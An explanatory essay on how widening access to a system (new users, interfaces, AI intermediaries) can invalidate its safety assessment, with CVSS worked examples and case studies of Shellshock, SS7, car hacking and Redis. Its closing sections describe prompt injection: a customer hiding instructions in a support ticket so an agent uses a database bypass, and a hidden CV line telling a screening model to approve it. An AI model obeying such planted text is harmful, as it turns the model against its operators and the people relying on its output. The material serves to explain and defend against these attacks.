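# How widening access to a system can invalidate its safety assessment

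## What does a safety judgement assume about who can reach a system?

A safety assessment is a judgement that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in use. For software, part of that judgement is about who the users are. An engineer may leave a flaw in place because only trusted colleagues can trigger it. That may be reasonable until somebody connects the system to the internet, sells it to the public or lets people use it through an AI program. Each of these changes removes the reason for accepting the flaw, even if the flaw itself stays the same. Computer security engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. It now affects AI too, because developers release the same model to one group of users after another, and companies attach AI programs to older software that strangers could not previously operate.

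In the winter of 2016–17, a six-year-old girl in Texas asked her parents' Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, to play dollhouse with her and get her one. According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), a $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies arrived. When a San Diego television station covered the story, a presenter repeated the girl's words on air, and Echo devices in viewers' homes tried to order dollhouses too. The Register reported only attempted orders, while Fortune (2017) reported actual purchases. The Echo took orders from anyone who spoke its wake word, which was harmless as long as every voice it heard belonged to someone entitled to spend the money.

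*Access* here means the ability of a person or program to send input to a system, receive its output or use its functions. *Reachability* is narrower and means whether a given party can, in practice, trigger a given flaw or function. Every visitor to a shop's website has access to the site, but may be unable to trigger a flaw in the staff login area. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, makes the same distinction when it explains that a flaw does harm only if somebody is able to exploit it and has a path to it.

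A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can use to break a system's security or safety requirements, so the definition requires someone able to use the flaw. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a weakness that "a threat source" could exploit or trigger. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a long-established centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists "environmental changes" among the causes, alongside defects in the code. A feature can therefore become a vulnerability without any change to the program's code.

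Before that happens, the feature is a *tolerated quirk*, a known or unexamined behaviour that stays in place because nobody expects harm from the people who can trigger it. Microsoft has made one such tolerance into written policy. Under its severity guide for Windows flaws, the same exploitable memory error can be classified in three ways, depending on who can trigger it. Microsoft rates the error as critical if an anonymous person can trigger it over the network, and as important, one step lower, if the person must first log in as an ordinary user. If only an administrator can trigger it, Microsoft treats it as a reliability problem, because administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition".

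A policy like this rests on a *threat model*, a statement of who might cause harm, what they can reach and what they could do. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, the internet engineers' guide to writing about security, say that a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope. They largely ruled out attacks in which an attacker already controls one of the two communicating computers. Arkko and Farrell (2020) revisited that choice in *RFC 3552 additions*. Ruling threats out is legitimate, since nearly every system would fall to a sufficiently determined attacker, but somebody has to revisit the exclusions.

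The threat model also determines where to put the *trust boundary*, the line at which a system starts checking input instead of treating it as well meant. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. In Microsoft's examples, data crosses such a line when internet traffic reaches a server program, or when somebody picks up a USB stick in a car park and opens one of the documents on it.

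### What "safe" is short for

A judgement that a system is safe assumes particular users, a particular interface and a particular volume of use. An assumption about who can reach the system is an *access assumption*. Microsoft states one in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws deserve a security update. Windows Server Containers let several applications share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the machine. Under these criteria, the containers are not meant for "hostile multitenancy", where the tenants may attack one another. The assumption holds for a company that runs its own applications in the containers, but not for a hosting firm that rents them to strangers, even though the software is the same.

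The discipline of system safety, which developed around aircraft and similar machinery, treats safety as a property of the whole system in its setting, including the people, and holds that a system that was safe at first can drift into riskier states. Paris and Rismani (2025) summarise this position in *When Openness Fails*, which examines whether "open" AI models deliver the benefits that their developers promise. To judge this, they argue, an assessor also has to ask who will reuse the model, for what and under which conditions.

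*Widening of access* is any change that lets new people, interfaces or programs reach a system, or that makes more available through an existing access point. These changes often happen together, but it is useful to distinguish them because each makes a different part of the longer sentence false.

The videoconferencing company Zoom grew from about 10 million daily users in December 2019 to 200 million by March 2020, according to a message from its chief executive, Eric Yuan, reported by WGCU News (2020). Yuan told customers that Zoom had built the platform primarily for "large institutions with full IT support". An IT department chooses settings, trains staff and notices odd behaviour. A family or primary school that opens an account during a lockdown has nobody to do this, so it lacks those safeguards even though the product is the same.

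A new interface can widen access to a system even when its intended users stay the same. Long before the Echo existed, Amazon's customers could order goods through an account on a screen. The Echo added ordering by voice, and its microphones can pick up children and televisions as well as the account holder.

An **AI intermediary** is an AI agent or service that stands between outside input and a system that people or fixed programs used to operate. An *AI agent* is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as one that searches a mailbox or runs a database query. A surrounding program runs each tool the model requests and returns the result to it as text, repeating this until the task is done. Suppose a company's agent answers support tickets and holds the company's credentials for the customer database. A customer who hides instructions in a ticket may get the agent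 to follow them, which is called *prompt injection*. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, by Park, describes a database connector whose "read-only" restriction had a publicly documented bypass. Using the bypass required sending database commands, which customers could not do. Park points out that the same bug becomes reachable when an agent that reads tickets writes those commands, because a customer can then use the bypass through the agent.

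**New capabilities for the same users.** A shop's chat assistant answers questions about deliveries, and after an update it can also issue refunds. The customers are the same, but a trick that used to produce a silly answer now costs the shop money. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who write about the risk of people losing control of AI systems, distinguish a system's deployment context (what people use it for, and where) from its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). An operator can expand a system's affordances and permissions without adding any users, so a reviewer who checks only the list of users will miss the change.

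**Volume of use** can invalidate a judgement even when the other four stay the same. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident teams, describes a fault in its specification for scoring software flaws that leaks a small amount of memory each time somebody exploits it. A single leak is negligible, but enough of them make the service completely unavailable, even with no new users or interfaces. Heavier use also exposes faults so rare that a small group would probably never see them. Zoom's growth brought both a different kind of user and twenty times as many users.

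### One flaw, scored for two audiences

The specification that contains the memory-leak example defines the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 is convenient here because it uses an explicit formula, so the contribution of reachability is visible as a number. (The newer edition of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, version 4.0, gives up the arithmetic for a lookup, as Radical Notion's *How is a CVSS score calculated?* explains.)

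Take a flaw that lets an attacker read everything on a system, alter everything and shut it down. In CVSS terms its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is High in each case, and High carries the value 0.56. Assume also that the attack works reliably (low attack complexity, 0.77), that no other person has to click on anything (no user interaction, 0.85), and that the damage stays among resources under the same security authority (unchanged scope). The impact part of the score is then:

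1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148

6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87

Nothing in those two lines depends on who the attacker is. That enters through the exploitability part, which multiplies a constant, 8.22, by four factors in this order: attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. If only an administrator working on the machine itself can trigger the flaw, the attack vector is Local (0.55) and the privileges required are High (0.27):

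8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80

If anybody on the network can trigger it without an account, the attack vector is Network (0.85) and the privileges required are None (0.85):

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. For the administrator, 5.87 + 0.80 = 6.67, which becomes 6.7. For the stranger, 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which becomes 9.8. FIRST labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 medium and scores from 9.0 upwards critical, so the flaw skips the "high" band entirely. Changing one factor at a time shows where the increase comes from:

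| Who can trigger the flaw | Attack vector | Privileges required | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator on the machine | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 6.7 (medium) |
| An administrator over the network | 0.85 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 7.2 (high) |
| Anyone who can run a program on the machine | 0.55 | 0.85 | 2.52 | 8.4 (high) |
| Anyone on the network | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.8 (critical) |

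Removing the need for privileges raises the severity score more than adding a network connection does. If an organisation puts an administrator's tool online but keeps the login, the score rises by half a point. If it then lets anyone trigger the flaw, either by removing the login or by letting an agent with administrator rights act on requests from the public, the score rises another 2.6 points, to 9.8.

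The formula also gives a higher score when a system that is already open to attackers gains more power. FIRST gives the example of a network service that one operator runs with administrator privileges and another runs with reduced ones. The same flaw has high impacts for the first operator and perhaps low impacts for the second. If all three impacts are Low, each with a value of 0.22, and anybody on the network can attack, the score is 7.3. If the service has its full privileges, the score is 9.8, even though the same people can reach it.

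The scores probably understate the effect of widening access in one respect. Exploitability rises almost fivefold between the first row of the table and the last, but the total rises by less than half because the formula adds exploitability to impact. A flaw with these impacts and unchanged scope scores at least 6.0, whatever the values of the four factors. By contrast, the expected harm from attacks on a flaw is zero if nobody hostile can reach it, however bad the worst case would be. Microsoft's rule that administrator-only flaws raise no security concern is closer to an expected-harm judgement. It is also more fragile because it depends entirely on the access assumption, whereas a score of 6.7 keeps the flaw on somebody's list of problems even if that assumption is wrong.

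Most readers of a published score will not see it change when access to the system changes. FIRST provides "environmental" metrics that let an organisation override the standard values for its own setting, and its specification describes a function that needs high privileges by default but none in a particular installation. If an organisation enters the values for network access and no required privileges, the administrator's flaw scores 9.8. But these metrics are optional, and vendors typically publish only the base score.

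A CVSS score does not account for how many people will try to exploit a flaw. Network flaws get a higher value on the assumption that more potential attackers can reach them, but FIRST places the number of customers using a product outside the scope of CVSS, so a flaw scores the same whether the product has fifty users or fifty million. Analysts must also assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, so the score leaves out one of the main effects of a larger group, which is that someone is more likely to find it. FIRST warns in its *User Guide* (2019) that the score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk, which also depends on exposure and threat.

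The group behind CVSS set the formula's constants from judgement. It sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it reproduced those bands, accepting errors of up to half a point. NIST (2022) evaluated the equations and noted that there had been no ground truth to base them on. The increase from 6.7 to 9.8 therefore reflects how much experienced responders think reachability matters, and the ratio between the scores doesn't measure how many times more dangerous a vulnerability becomes.

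### Was the assumption ever true?

The claim that widening access invalidated a safety assessment is fully supported only if the assessment relied on an assumption about access that was true at the time and that a later change made false. Sometimes a wider release is not to blame for an accident that follows it. The assumption may never have been true, or the flaw may have been unknown, in which case nobody had relied on the assumption to accept the flaw.

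Rescorla and Korver give examples in their advice to designers of internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. Many organisations put a firewall around an internal network and take few precautions inside it. Rescorla and Korver argue that designers cannot count on such a "walled garden", partly because protocols from closed environments often end up on the internet, "thus creating serious vulnerabilities". An assumption that was true in the closed environment then becomes false. They add that insiders are among the most serious threats and are already within the wall. If a designer had assumed that everyone inside meant well, the assumption was false from the start, and opening the network only increased the number of people who could exploit it. Their remaining reason, that networks which look disconnected may not be, could involve an assumption that became false or one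 that always was. Somebody may have reconfigured the network since the assessment, or it may never have been isolated.

People can disagree about how to classify a case, as they do with Microsoft's treatment of administrators. Microsoft reasons that administrators already control a device's security and can switch its protections off, so an administrator who breaks into the kernel gains nothing that matters. SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* reports that researchers at the security firm SafeBreach object that this reasoning ignores malicious administrators and malware that has obtained administrator rights. Both sides agree on what the code does, but if SafeBreach is right about who holds those rights in practice, Microsoft's assumption fails even without any widening of access.

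Showing that only administrators can trigger a flaw may be hard. In Microsoft's *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019), an employee recalls a report whose demonstration needed administrator privileges, which would normally have meant no further action. The team studied the code and found no way to trigger the flaw without those privileges, but fixed it anyway because it could not be confident that none existed.

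If a service has been public since its launch and someone discovers a fault in it years later, access played no part in the original mistake. But if the service was closed, and nobody looked for faults for that reason, the assessment relied on access staying restricted. Opening the service later makes that assumption false. Such a case partly supports the claim that widening access can invalidate an assessment, though the assessment was already incomplete because nobody had looked for faults.

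Whether wider access made an assumption false, or the assumption was never true, can depend on which assessment is being tested. If the Echo is treated as a change to Amazon's ordering system, it made a true assumption false, because an order used to require somebody at the account holder's screen. If it is treated as a separate product, the assumption was never true, because the Echo shared living rooms with children and televisions from the day it went on sale. Zoom's case is also mixed. Its enterprise customers had IT departments and the newcomers of 2020 did not, so its users had changed. But "we never designed for this" is also a convenient explanation for a company to give, and in the same message Zoom conceded that it had fallen short of its own privacy and security expectations. This suggests that some of the faults would have mattered for the old customers as well.

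The same caution applies to Park's database connector. It was built to link AI models to databases, so there was never a period when only careful human operators sent it commands. Whether an assumption about who could reach the system became false depends on how each company used the connector. If a company at first let only its own engineers query the database through the agent, the assumption was true until the same agent began reading tickets from the public. The assumption was false from the start at any company that connected the ticket queue on the first day.

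## What happened when older systems were opened to strangers?

Four systems that predate AI agents show this change happening over years or decades: a command program on Unix-like computers, the network telephone companies use to send each other instructions, the wiring inside cars, and a database. In all four, engineers left something unguarded because they expected only trusted people to reach it. As with Park's connector, the question for each is whether a later change made a true assumption about access false, the assumption was never true, or nobody knew of the flaw.

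### Shellshock

Bash is a shell, a program that reads commands and runs them, and it has long come with Linux and similar operating systems. When one program starts another on these systems, it passes on environment variables, which are named pieces of text that hold settings such as the user's language. Bash also used these variables to pass on functions, which are named groups of commands. If a user wanted a second copy of Bash, started by the first, to have a function they had defined, the first copy wrote the function as text in an environment variable and the second copy read it back in. In one of the first public announcements of the flaw, which Wheeler quotes, Florian Weimer explains that Bash recognised a function by the characters at the start of the variable's text.

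Bash mistakenly passed the whole text to the part of the program that interprets commands, when it should have stored the function and stopped where the function ended. As a result, it immediately ran any command that somebody had added after the function. Portcullis Labs' *CVE-2014-6271 (Shellshock)* demonstrates this with a command that prints a harmless message.

Stéphane Chazelas, who discovered the flaw, later used an old change log and a discussion from the time to date it to August 1989, when it first appeared in version 1.03 (Chazelas, 2014, *Shellshock timeline*). There were no web servers then, and the environment variables that reached Bash normally came from the person using the computer or from a program running on that person's behalf. Anyone who could plant a command in a variable could usually have typed the same command, so the flaw gave them no new abilities. Microsoft's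 rule about administrators, described above, rests on the same reasoning.

Web servers let strangers write some of the environment variables that Bash read. An early way to produce a page on demand was to start a separate program for each request and describe the request to it in environment variables. The description included headers, the lines in which a browser gives details such as its name and version, and a visitor can put any text in a header. If the program was a Bash script, or started Bash, the visitor's text arrived where Bash looked for functions. The official description of the flaw, which h4r1337 reproduces in *CVE-2014-6271*, also lists a feature of the remote-login program OpenSSH that administrators use to restrict what a user may run, and the software that configures a computer's connection when it joins a network. In each case, text crossed a trust boundary on its way to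 Bash, and the people who had built the route did not know that Bash might execute it.

Chazelas reported the flaw to Bash's maintainer, Chet Ramey, on 12 September 2014, and it was announced publicly on 24 September with a patch. Within days, attackers were using it against web servers. The patch was small, but researchers soon found several related flaws in the same code, so administrators who had updated once had to update again. Every version from 1.03 to 4.3, covering 25 years of releases, needed the repair.

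Shellshock only partly supports the claim that widening access can invalidate a safety assessment, because there was hardly an assessment to invalidate. Nobody seems to have known that Bash executed the extra text, so nobody had weighed the danger and accepted it. Bachmeyer (2025), in *How to do secure coding and create secure software*, calls it clearly a vulnerability in Bash and doubts whether the way Bash exported functions was documented at all. That doubt bears on who could have caught the problem. Web server developers knew they were passing on strangers' text but had little reason to think a shell would run it. Bash's developers could have found the fault in the code, but in 1989 they had no reason to expect input from strangers.

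### SS7

Signalling System No. 7, or SS7, is the set of protocols telephone companies use to tell each other how to connect calls, deliver text messages and find a customer's phone. According to Wired, SS7 is why a text arrives whether the recipient is at home or roaming on a foreign network. When a customer travels abroad, the foreign operator tells the home operator that the phone is on its network, and the home operator redirects calls and texts there.

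The designers of SS7 built it for a small group of carriers that trusted one another, and they did not include a way to authenticate the sender of a message. This was reasonable for a closed group, because the members were large companies that depended on each other's cooperation, and a carrier that sent false messages would have been cheating its own business partners. But new operators joined, and some of them sold access to other firms. By 2017 a connection cost about 1,000 euros, according to a report in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that Schneier (2017) cites in *Criminals are Now Exploiting SS7 Flaws to Hack Smartphone Two-Factor Authentication Systems*. Schneier explains that anyone with such a connection could send a routing request, and the network might not check where it came from.

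In 2014, researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl found flaws in SS7 that let an attacker intercept a victim's calls, or use a radio antenna to collect all of a nearby user's calls and texts, according to Graham Cluley's *Bank robbers exploited SS7 weaknesses to drain 2SV-protected accounts*. A later test targeted US congressman Ted Lieu, with his consent. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited SS7 flaws to empty Germans' bank accounts* reports that John Hering, founder of the security company Lookout, said at the time that the average person need not worry about most of these attacks. His view was reasonable then, because exploiting SS7 had "typically been reserved for governments or surveillance contractors", according to *We Were Warned About Flaws in the Mobile Data Backbone for Years* (2017), from Lieu's office.

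In January 2017 thieves used SS7 to steal from bank customers in Germany. The banks protected transfers with a one-time code texted to the customer's phone, so a stolen password was not enough to move money. According to Cluley, the thieves first infected customers' computers with malware that collected account numbers, login details and phone numbers. Then, in the middle of the night, they used SS7 to redirect the victims' text messages to their own phones, which gave them the codes to approve withdrawals. O2-Telefonica, one of the mobile operators affected, confirmed that the attack had come from a foreign provider's network, and Help Net Security thinks the thieves had probably bought their access. IBTimes UK's *SS7 hack* notes that the names of the banks and the sums stolen had not been made public.

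SS7 comes closest of the four cases to fully supporting the claim. The carriers relied on the assumption that every sender was a trusted member, which was a fair description of their network until its growth made it false. After access had already widened, banks made SS7 a much more valuable target by letting a text message approve a bank transfer. If a bank assumed that only the phone's owner could read the text, it could have learned from the 2014 demonstrations that this was wrong, so the widening of access does not excuse an assessment made after that date.

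Repair is difficult because the thieves used a function that honest operators need. An operator can refuse implausible requests, such as a claim that a phone has jumped to another continent within minutes. But it can't refuse every foreign request to redirect a customer's messages without cutting off its own customers when they travel. Nobody can issue a patch for SS7 as Ramey did for Bash, because no single company owns the protocol and each operator has to defend its own network. The thieves could still exploit the weakness two years after Engel and Nohl's findings. Banks could have responded more quickly by no longer sending codes by text message, but they would have had to move their customers to another method.

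### Cars

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, with separate ones for the brakes, the engine, the radio and so on. They are connected by an internal network, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN). Any computer on it can send messages to the others, which allows features such as a radio that gets louder as the car speeds up. Mechanics connect to the same network through a diagnostic port near the driver's seat, which US law requires.

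In May 2010 a team from the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington, with Karl Koscher as first author, published experiments on a complete car. The researchers plugged a computer into the diagnostic port and found that they could control critical parts of the vehicle. For example, they could apply the brakes on individual wheels, or disable the brakes, whatever the driver did. In questions and answers quoted in UC San Diego's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), they wrote that car owners should not be overly concerned for the time being. They wanted the industry to treat the work as a "wake-up call", because future cars would have more computer control and more wireless connections.

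Many people dismissed the attack, as Engadget did in its headline *Hackers can remotely disable your car's brakes, create sensationalist headlines* (2010). Others pointed out that an attacker who can get inside a car can simply cut the brake lines. Hale (2010), in *Onboard Computers Subject to Attack?*, thought a driver would notice a laptop attached to the dashboard. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Automobile Security Analysis* (2010) wrote that anyone with physical access to a system already controls it. But Hale and the commenter also described cases where their objections would fail. Hale imagined a device in the port that could be controlled wirelessly, and the commenter said the real worry was an attacker who got in through Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or OnStar, General Motors' built-in mobile connection.

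The same two universities took up that question the following year. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, called the criticism of the 2010 work "justifiable" and set out to learn whether an attacker could reach the internal network without touching the car. They examined a moderately priced sedan, of which the manufacturer had made between 100,000 and 200,000 in that model year, and found a way in through every type of connection they studied. Each one gave them complete control of the vehicle's systems. They also rated how much work each attack would take to develop and how many cars it could affect:

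| Route into the car | What the attacker needs | Scale | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic port (2010 study) | To plug a device into the car | Small | Low |
| CD with an update file | To get a disc into the player | Small | Medium |
| CD with an altered song | A driver who plays the song | Medium | Medium to high |
| Mechanics' diagnostic device | Access to the workshop's network | Can spread by itself | Low |
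| Bluetooth, through the driver's phone | A malicious app on a phone the car already knows | Large | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth, directly | Hours spent near the running car | Small | Low to medium |
| Mobile phone network | To telephone the car | Large | Medium to high |

The assumption that an attacker needs physical access to a car's diagnostic port depends on a second assumption, that the attacker cannot reach the device mechanics plug into it. A laptop controls this device over the workshop's Wi-Fi. The device required no password, so its security depended entirely on keeping strangers off that network. Checkoway and colleagues found that an attacker on the network could take over the device and use it to infect each car that a mechanic connected. They also wrote a program that spread from one device to the next on its own. An attacker with this program would never need to go near a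 car, because the mechanics would plug in the device themselves.

The direct Bluetooth attack worked by guessing the code that a car displays for the driver to type in when connecting a new phone. This car also answered connection attempts when nobody had asked it to. Checkoway and colleagues could try eight or nine codes a minute, and they calculated that finding the right one for a single car would take about ten hours on average. Their three attempts took 13.5 hours, 12.5 hours and 15 minutes. Spending ten hours beside a running car is impractical for a thief who wants that particular car, but one who would accept any car could try a thousand at once as they left a large car park. The researchers expected this to find the code for at least one car within a minute.

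The attack over the mobile network worked because of a misunderstanding between suppliers. One company's software, which turned sounds on a phone line into data, accepted messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the program that received the data had room for only about 100. A longer message spilled into neighbouring memory, where it could replace the program's instructions, and this happened before the car had checked who was calling. At first, an unintended safeguard kept the researchers from using the flaw. The car hung up on callers who had not proved their identity within 12 seconds, and the researchers' message took 14 seconds to send because it needed more than 300 bytes and the line carried about 21 bytes a second. They then found an error in the identity check that made the car accept certain wrong answers about once in every 256 attempts, and they got past the check by calling repeatedly.

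Checkoway and colleagues noticed that nearly all the flaws sat at places like this, where code from one organisation connected to code from another. Carmakers bought finished components to a specification, often without seeing the source code, so no single company could check the assumptions that each part's developers had made about the rest. The researchers had made a similar mistaken assumption in their earlier work, supposing that the manufacturer separated the car's internal networks for security. Industry experts told them that the reasons usually had more to do with capacity and with fitting the components together.

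Their explanation for the industry's lack of preparation is close to the idea of an access assumption. Manufacturers had not had to think about outside attackers, because cars were not connected to anything and anyone close enough to alter a car's systems could also do damage by hand. They compared this with personal computers in the early 1990s, when connecting to the internet exposed flaws that already existed.

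Communications of the ACM's *Hacking Cars* reported in 2011 that, even after the second study, carmakers were still trying to work out whether the risk to ordinary drivers was meaningful. In 2013 two security engineers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a cable. IT World Canada reported that representatives of both manufacturers argued this was not a hack because it required a wired connection. Toyota added that it focused on preventing attacks from wireless devices outside the vehicle, and that its systems were "robust and secure". Researchers had published wireless attacks of that sort two years earlier, though on another manufacturer's car.

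Miller and Valasek decided to show that they could hack a car remotely because manufacturers "blew us off because they said we required physical access", Miller told Scientific American for *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) explains that they chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee partly because its radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks. The radio's programs exchanged messages through a service that also accepted outside connections. They first connected to it over Wi-Fi, then discovered that they could do so over the mobile network from anywhere in the United States. A separate chip handled communication with the rest of the car, so taking over the radio did not immediately give them control of the brakes. But the radio could install new software on that chip,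 so they installed a version that sent whatever messages they wanted, which let them interfere with the steering and brakes.

Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, first heard from them in October 2014 and released a software update on 16 July 2015. Wired published its account of the demonstration on 21 July, and three days later the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) says the company knew of no injuries and had also blocked remote access to certain vehicle systems within the mobile network. The update and the network block both worked by narrowing access again. According to a chronology the company filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the updated radio no longer accepted commands from outside by default. Once the network block was in place, an attacker had to be near the car, even if its owner had not installed the update.

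Repairs could have begun earlier. A second chronology, also filed with NHTSA, shows that the radio's supplier knew the results of a security test in January 2014 and put its first improvements into new vehicles that July. Cars already on the road waited another year. General Motors took longer still with the car from the university studies. The researchers told the company privately in the spring of 2010 and did not publish the model. GM then took nearly five years to fully protect its vehicles, according to Wired's account, carried by Zeus News. Fiat Chrysler received a $105 million penalty in the same month as the Jeep recall, but for a separate matter, though news reports often put the two together. According to Scientific American, the penalty followed the company's failure to carry out 23 earlier recalls.

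The designers of the internal network assumed that an attacker had to be inside the car, which was true until cars were connected to mobile networks. Critics made the same assumption in 2010, when mass-produced cars already had Bluetooth and a mobile connection to the internal network, though nobody had yet demonstrated an attack through them. The critics were right that Koscher and his colleagues had shown only what happens after somebody gets in, but they wrongly treated the lack of a demonstrated way in as evidence that there was none. Manufacturers repeated the mistake in 2013, after researchers had published several ways in.

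### Redis

Redis is a database that keeps its data in a computer's working memory so that other programs, typically those behind a website, can fetch it quickly. Its creator, who writes under the name antirez, explained in a 2015 post that under its security model it was "totally insecure to let untrusted clients access the system", and told users to protect it from the outside world themselves. By default, any program that could connect to Redis could use every command without a password, including one that erased all the data. Another command changed the server's settings, including where it saved its files, and according to the documentation, an outsider could use this to run programs on the machine.

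He defended the decision on the grounds that security features add complexity. He estimated that 99.99% of the ways people use Redis involve a protected environment, where such features are only a burden. The estimate may well have been right about what people intended, but it was a poor guide to how many servers strangers could reach, because operators had exposed most of those servers by accident. In a typical case, as he later described it, somebody rents a virtual machine, installs Redis and finds that another computer cannot connect to it, so they open the machine's network port to everybody.

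Antirez acted because of a stream of reports about minor flaws, which he thought missed the point, given what an outsider could already do with the ordinary commands. In the same 2015 post, he published the steps he had used to break into his own laptop through Redis after a few minutes of preparation. Attackers copied them and compromised several servers around the world, so he altered the published steps to stop them working as written. In a 2018 post, he called the attacks his fault and described the next change to Redis as an attempt to make up for them.

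Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of Redis, doubted that making it accept only local connections by default would protect users. He expected that people whose connections were refused would look up the setting, delete it and be as exposed as before, without having learned why it was there. Version 3.2 introduced his alternative, called protected mode. If the operator has set neither a password nor a specific network address to listen on, Redis still accepts connections from other machines but answers them only with an error message that explains the danger and lists safer ways to allow the connection.

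Protected mode helped less than Redis's creator had hoped. Early searches on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, suggested that most Redis servers reachable from the internet were refusing outside requests. A breakdown by version then showed that many servers running version 4.0 were still open to anyone, though fewer than those running 3.0. Some people had installed Redis without knowing it, as part of another product. Others had used ready-made virtual machines whose creators had switched protected mode off because it annoyed users. He concluded that a safe default that users can easily disable reduces incidents somewhat but does not make them rare.

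Several years later, Trend Micro's *More than 8,000 unsecured Redis instances found in the cloud* still found servers with neither encryption nor a password, and mentioned an earlier fake ransomware campaign against 18,000 others. In October 2025, Wiz's *RediShell* counted about 330,000 Redis servers reachable from the internet, about 60,000 of which required no authentication. Wiz noted that the official Redis container, a ready-to-run package that many cloud customers use, did not require a password by default.

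Wiz had gone looking because it had found a flaw in the part of Redis that runs small scripts for users. These scripts are supposed to run in a sandbox, which keeps them from affecting the rest of the machine, but a memory error about 13 years old let an attacker break out. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0, although the attacker must first be able to log in, a requirement anyone can meet on a server with no password. In 2018 antirez had more or less predicted the problem. He was planning to deny administrative commands to ordinary users, to limit what a stranger could do on an exposed server, but he noted that scripts would have to stay available and that sandboxes are always imperfect.

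Redis differs from the other cases because its developers had published their assumption about access. Whether the assumption held depended on the operator. It stopped being true for a company that ran Redis on an internal network and later opened a port. It was never true for the person with the rented virtual machine, and antirez wrote that a fraction of installations had been like this from the start. Redis is therefore only mixed evidence that widening access can invalidate a safety assessment. It is better evidence that a warning in the documentation does little to keep an assumption true when many of the people who need the warning never read it.

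### How typical are these cases?

People remember these four systems because something went wrong with them. Engineers have connected many other closed systems to wider networks, and most of those changes probably led to nothing that anybody wrote about. Attackers also use only a small minority of published vulnerabilities. The four failures show how a wider audience can turn a tolerable flaw into a dangerous one, but estimating the odds for the next system would require counting all the systems that were opened, including those where nothing went wrong.

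The closest thing to such a count comes from Redis. In 2018 the security company Incapsula examined Redis servers that were open to the whole internet without a password and found signs of infection on 75% of them. News reports misreported this as 75% of all Redis servers, and antirez wrote his post partly to correct them. Exposure was very likely the cause, since the infection rate among open servers was high and attackers also targeted exposed servers that Incapsula had set up itself. But without the infection rate among protected servers, nobody can calculate how much exposure raised the risk.

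The rate also changed greatly over time. In earlier years, according to antirez, most exposed servers had come to no harm. A curious stranger might connect, look around and leave. Then cryptocurrency mining let intruders make money from any computer, and they began to break into the same servers in large numbers, although neither the software nor the exposure had changed much. SS7 followed a similar course. Its weakness was exploited mainly by governments and surveillance contractors before criminals used it to empty bank accounts. A few quiet years are weak evidence that opening a system was safe, because intruders may not yet have found a profitable use for it.

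The evidence from cars suggests that exposure does not always lead to attacks. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real attacks in 2011, and Fiat Chrysler knew of no injuries in 2015, when its cars had been reachable over the mobile network for at least a year. The company recalled cars after a demonstration by researchers who meant no harm. Wenyuan Xu, whose team at the University of South Carolina had tracked cars through their tyre-pressure sensors, told Communications of the ACM that the price of the equipment, about $1,500 for each tool, would put off most thieves. On this view, exposure matters less than whether an attack is profitable. ThaiCERT's *Critical Redis Vulnerability (CVSS 10.0) Enables Remote Code Execution* (2025) reported no attacks using the newest Redis flaw by 9 October, but Redis had released the patch only six days earlier, so the report is weak evidence either way.

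Selection can also hide harm, because victims notice some attacks more readily than others. Miners slow down the servers they take over and thieves empty bank accounts, so their victims have reason to investigate. A person whose calls someone has redirected or overheard may never find out. In the same Communications of the ACM article, Kevin Finisterre, a security consultant who had broken into a police car's computer at a police department's request, said he suspected that targeted attacks on cars were already happening and that those involved were keeping quiet, but he offered no evidence. Surveillance through SS7, however, had gone on for years before the bank thefts made the weakness widely known, and a count of publicly reported attacks would have missed most of it.

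## How do AI agents and services make old features exploitable?

In each of the older cases, a stranger had to send input in a form that the old system already understood, such as a web header, a routing request or a message to a car's radio. An AI agent can produce such input from ordinary prose. Someone with no direct access to a company's database can write a paragraph in English where an agent will read it, and the agent may turn it into database commands.

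### How prompt injection works

A language model receives its instructions and its material as one piece of text, called the prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a tool for recruiters. The developer writes an instruction to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and the tool adds each candidate's CV to the same prompt. The model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next after all the text so far. Nothing in this process firmly separates the developer's instruction from the CV, so if a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview, the model may do so.

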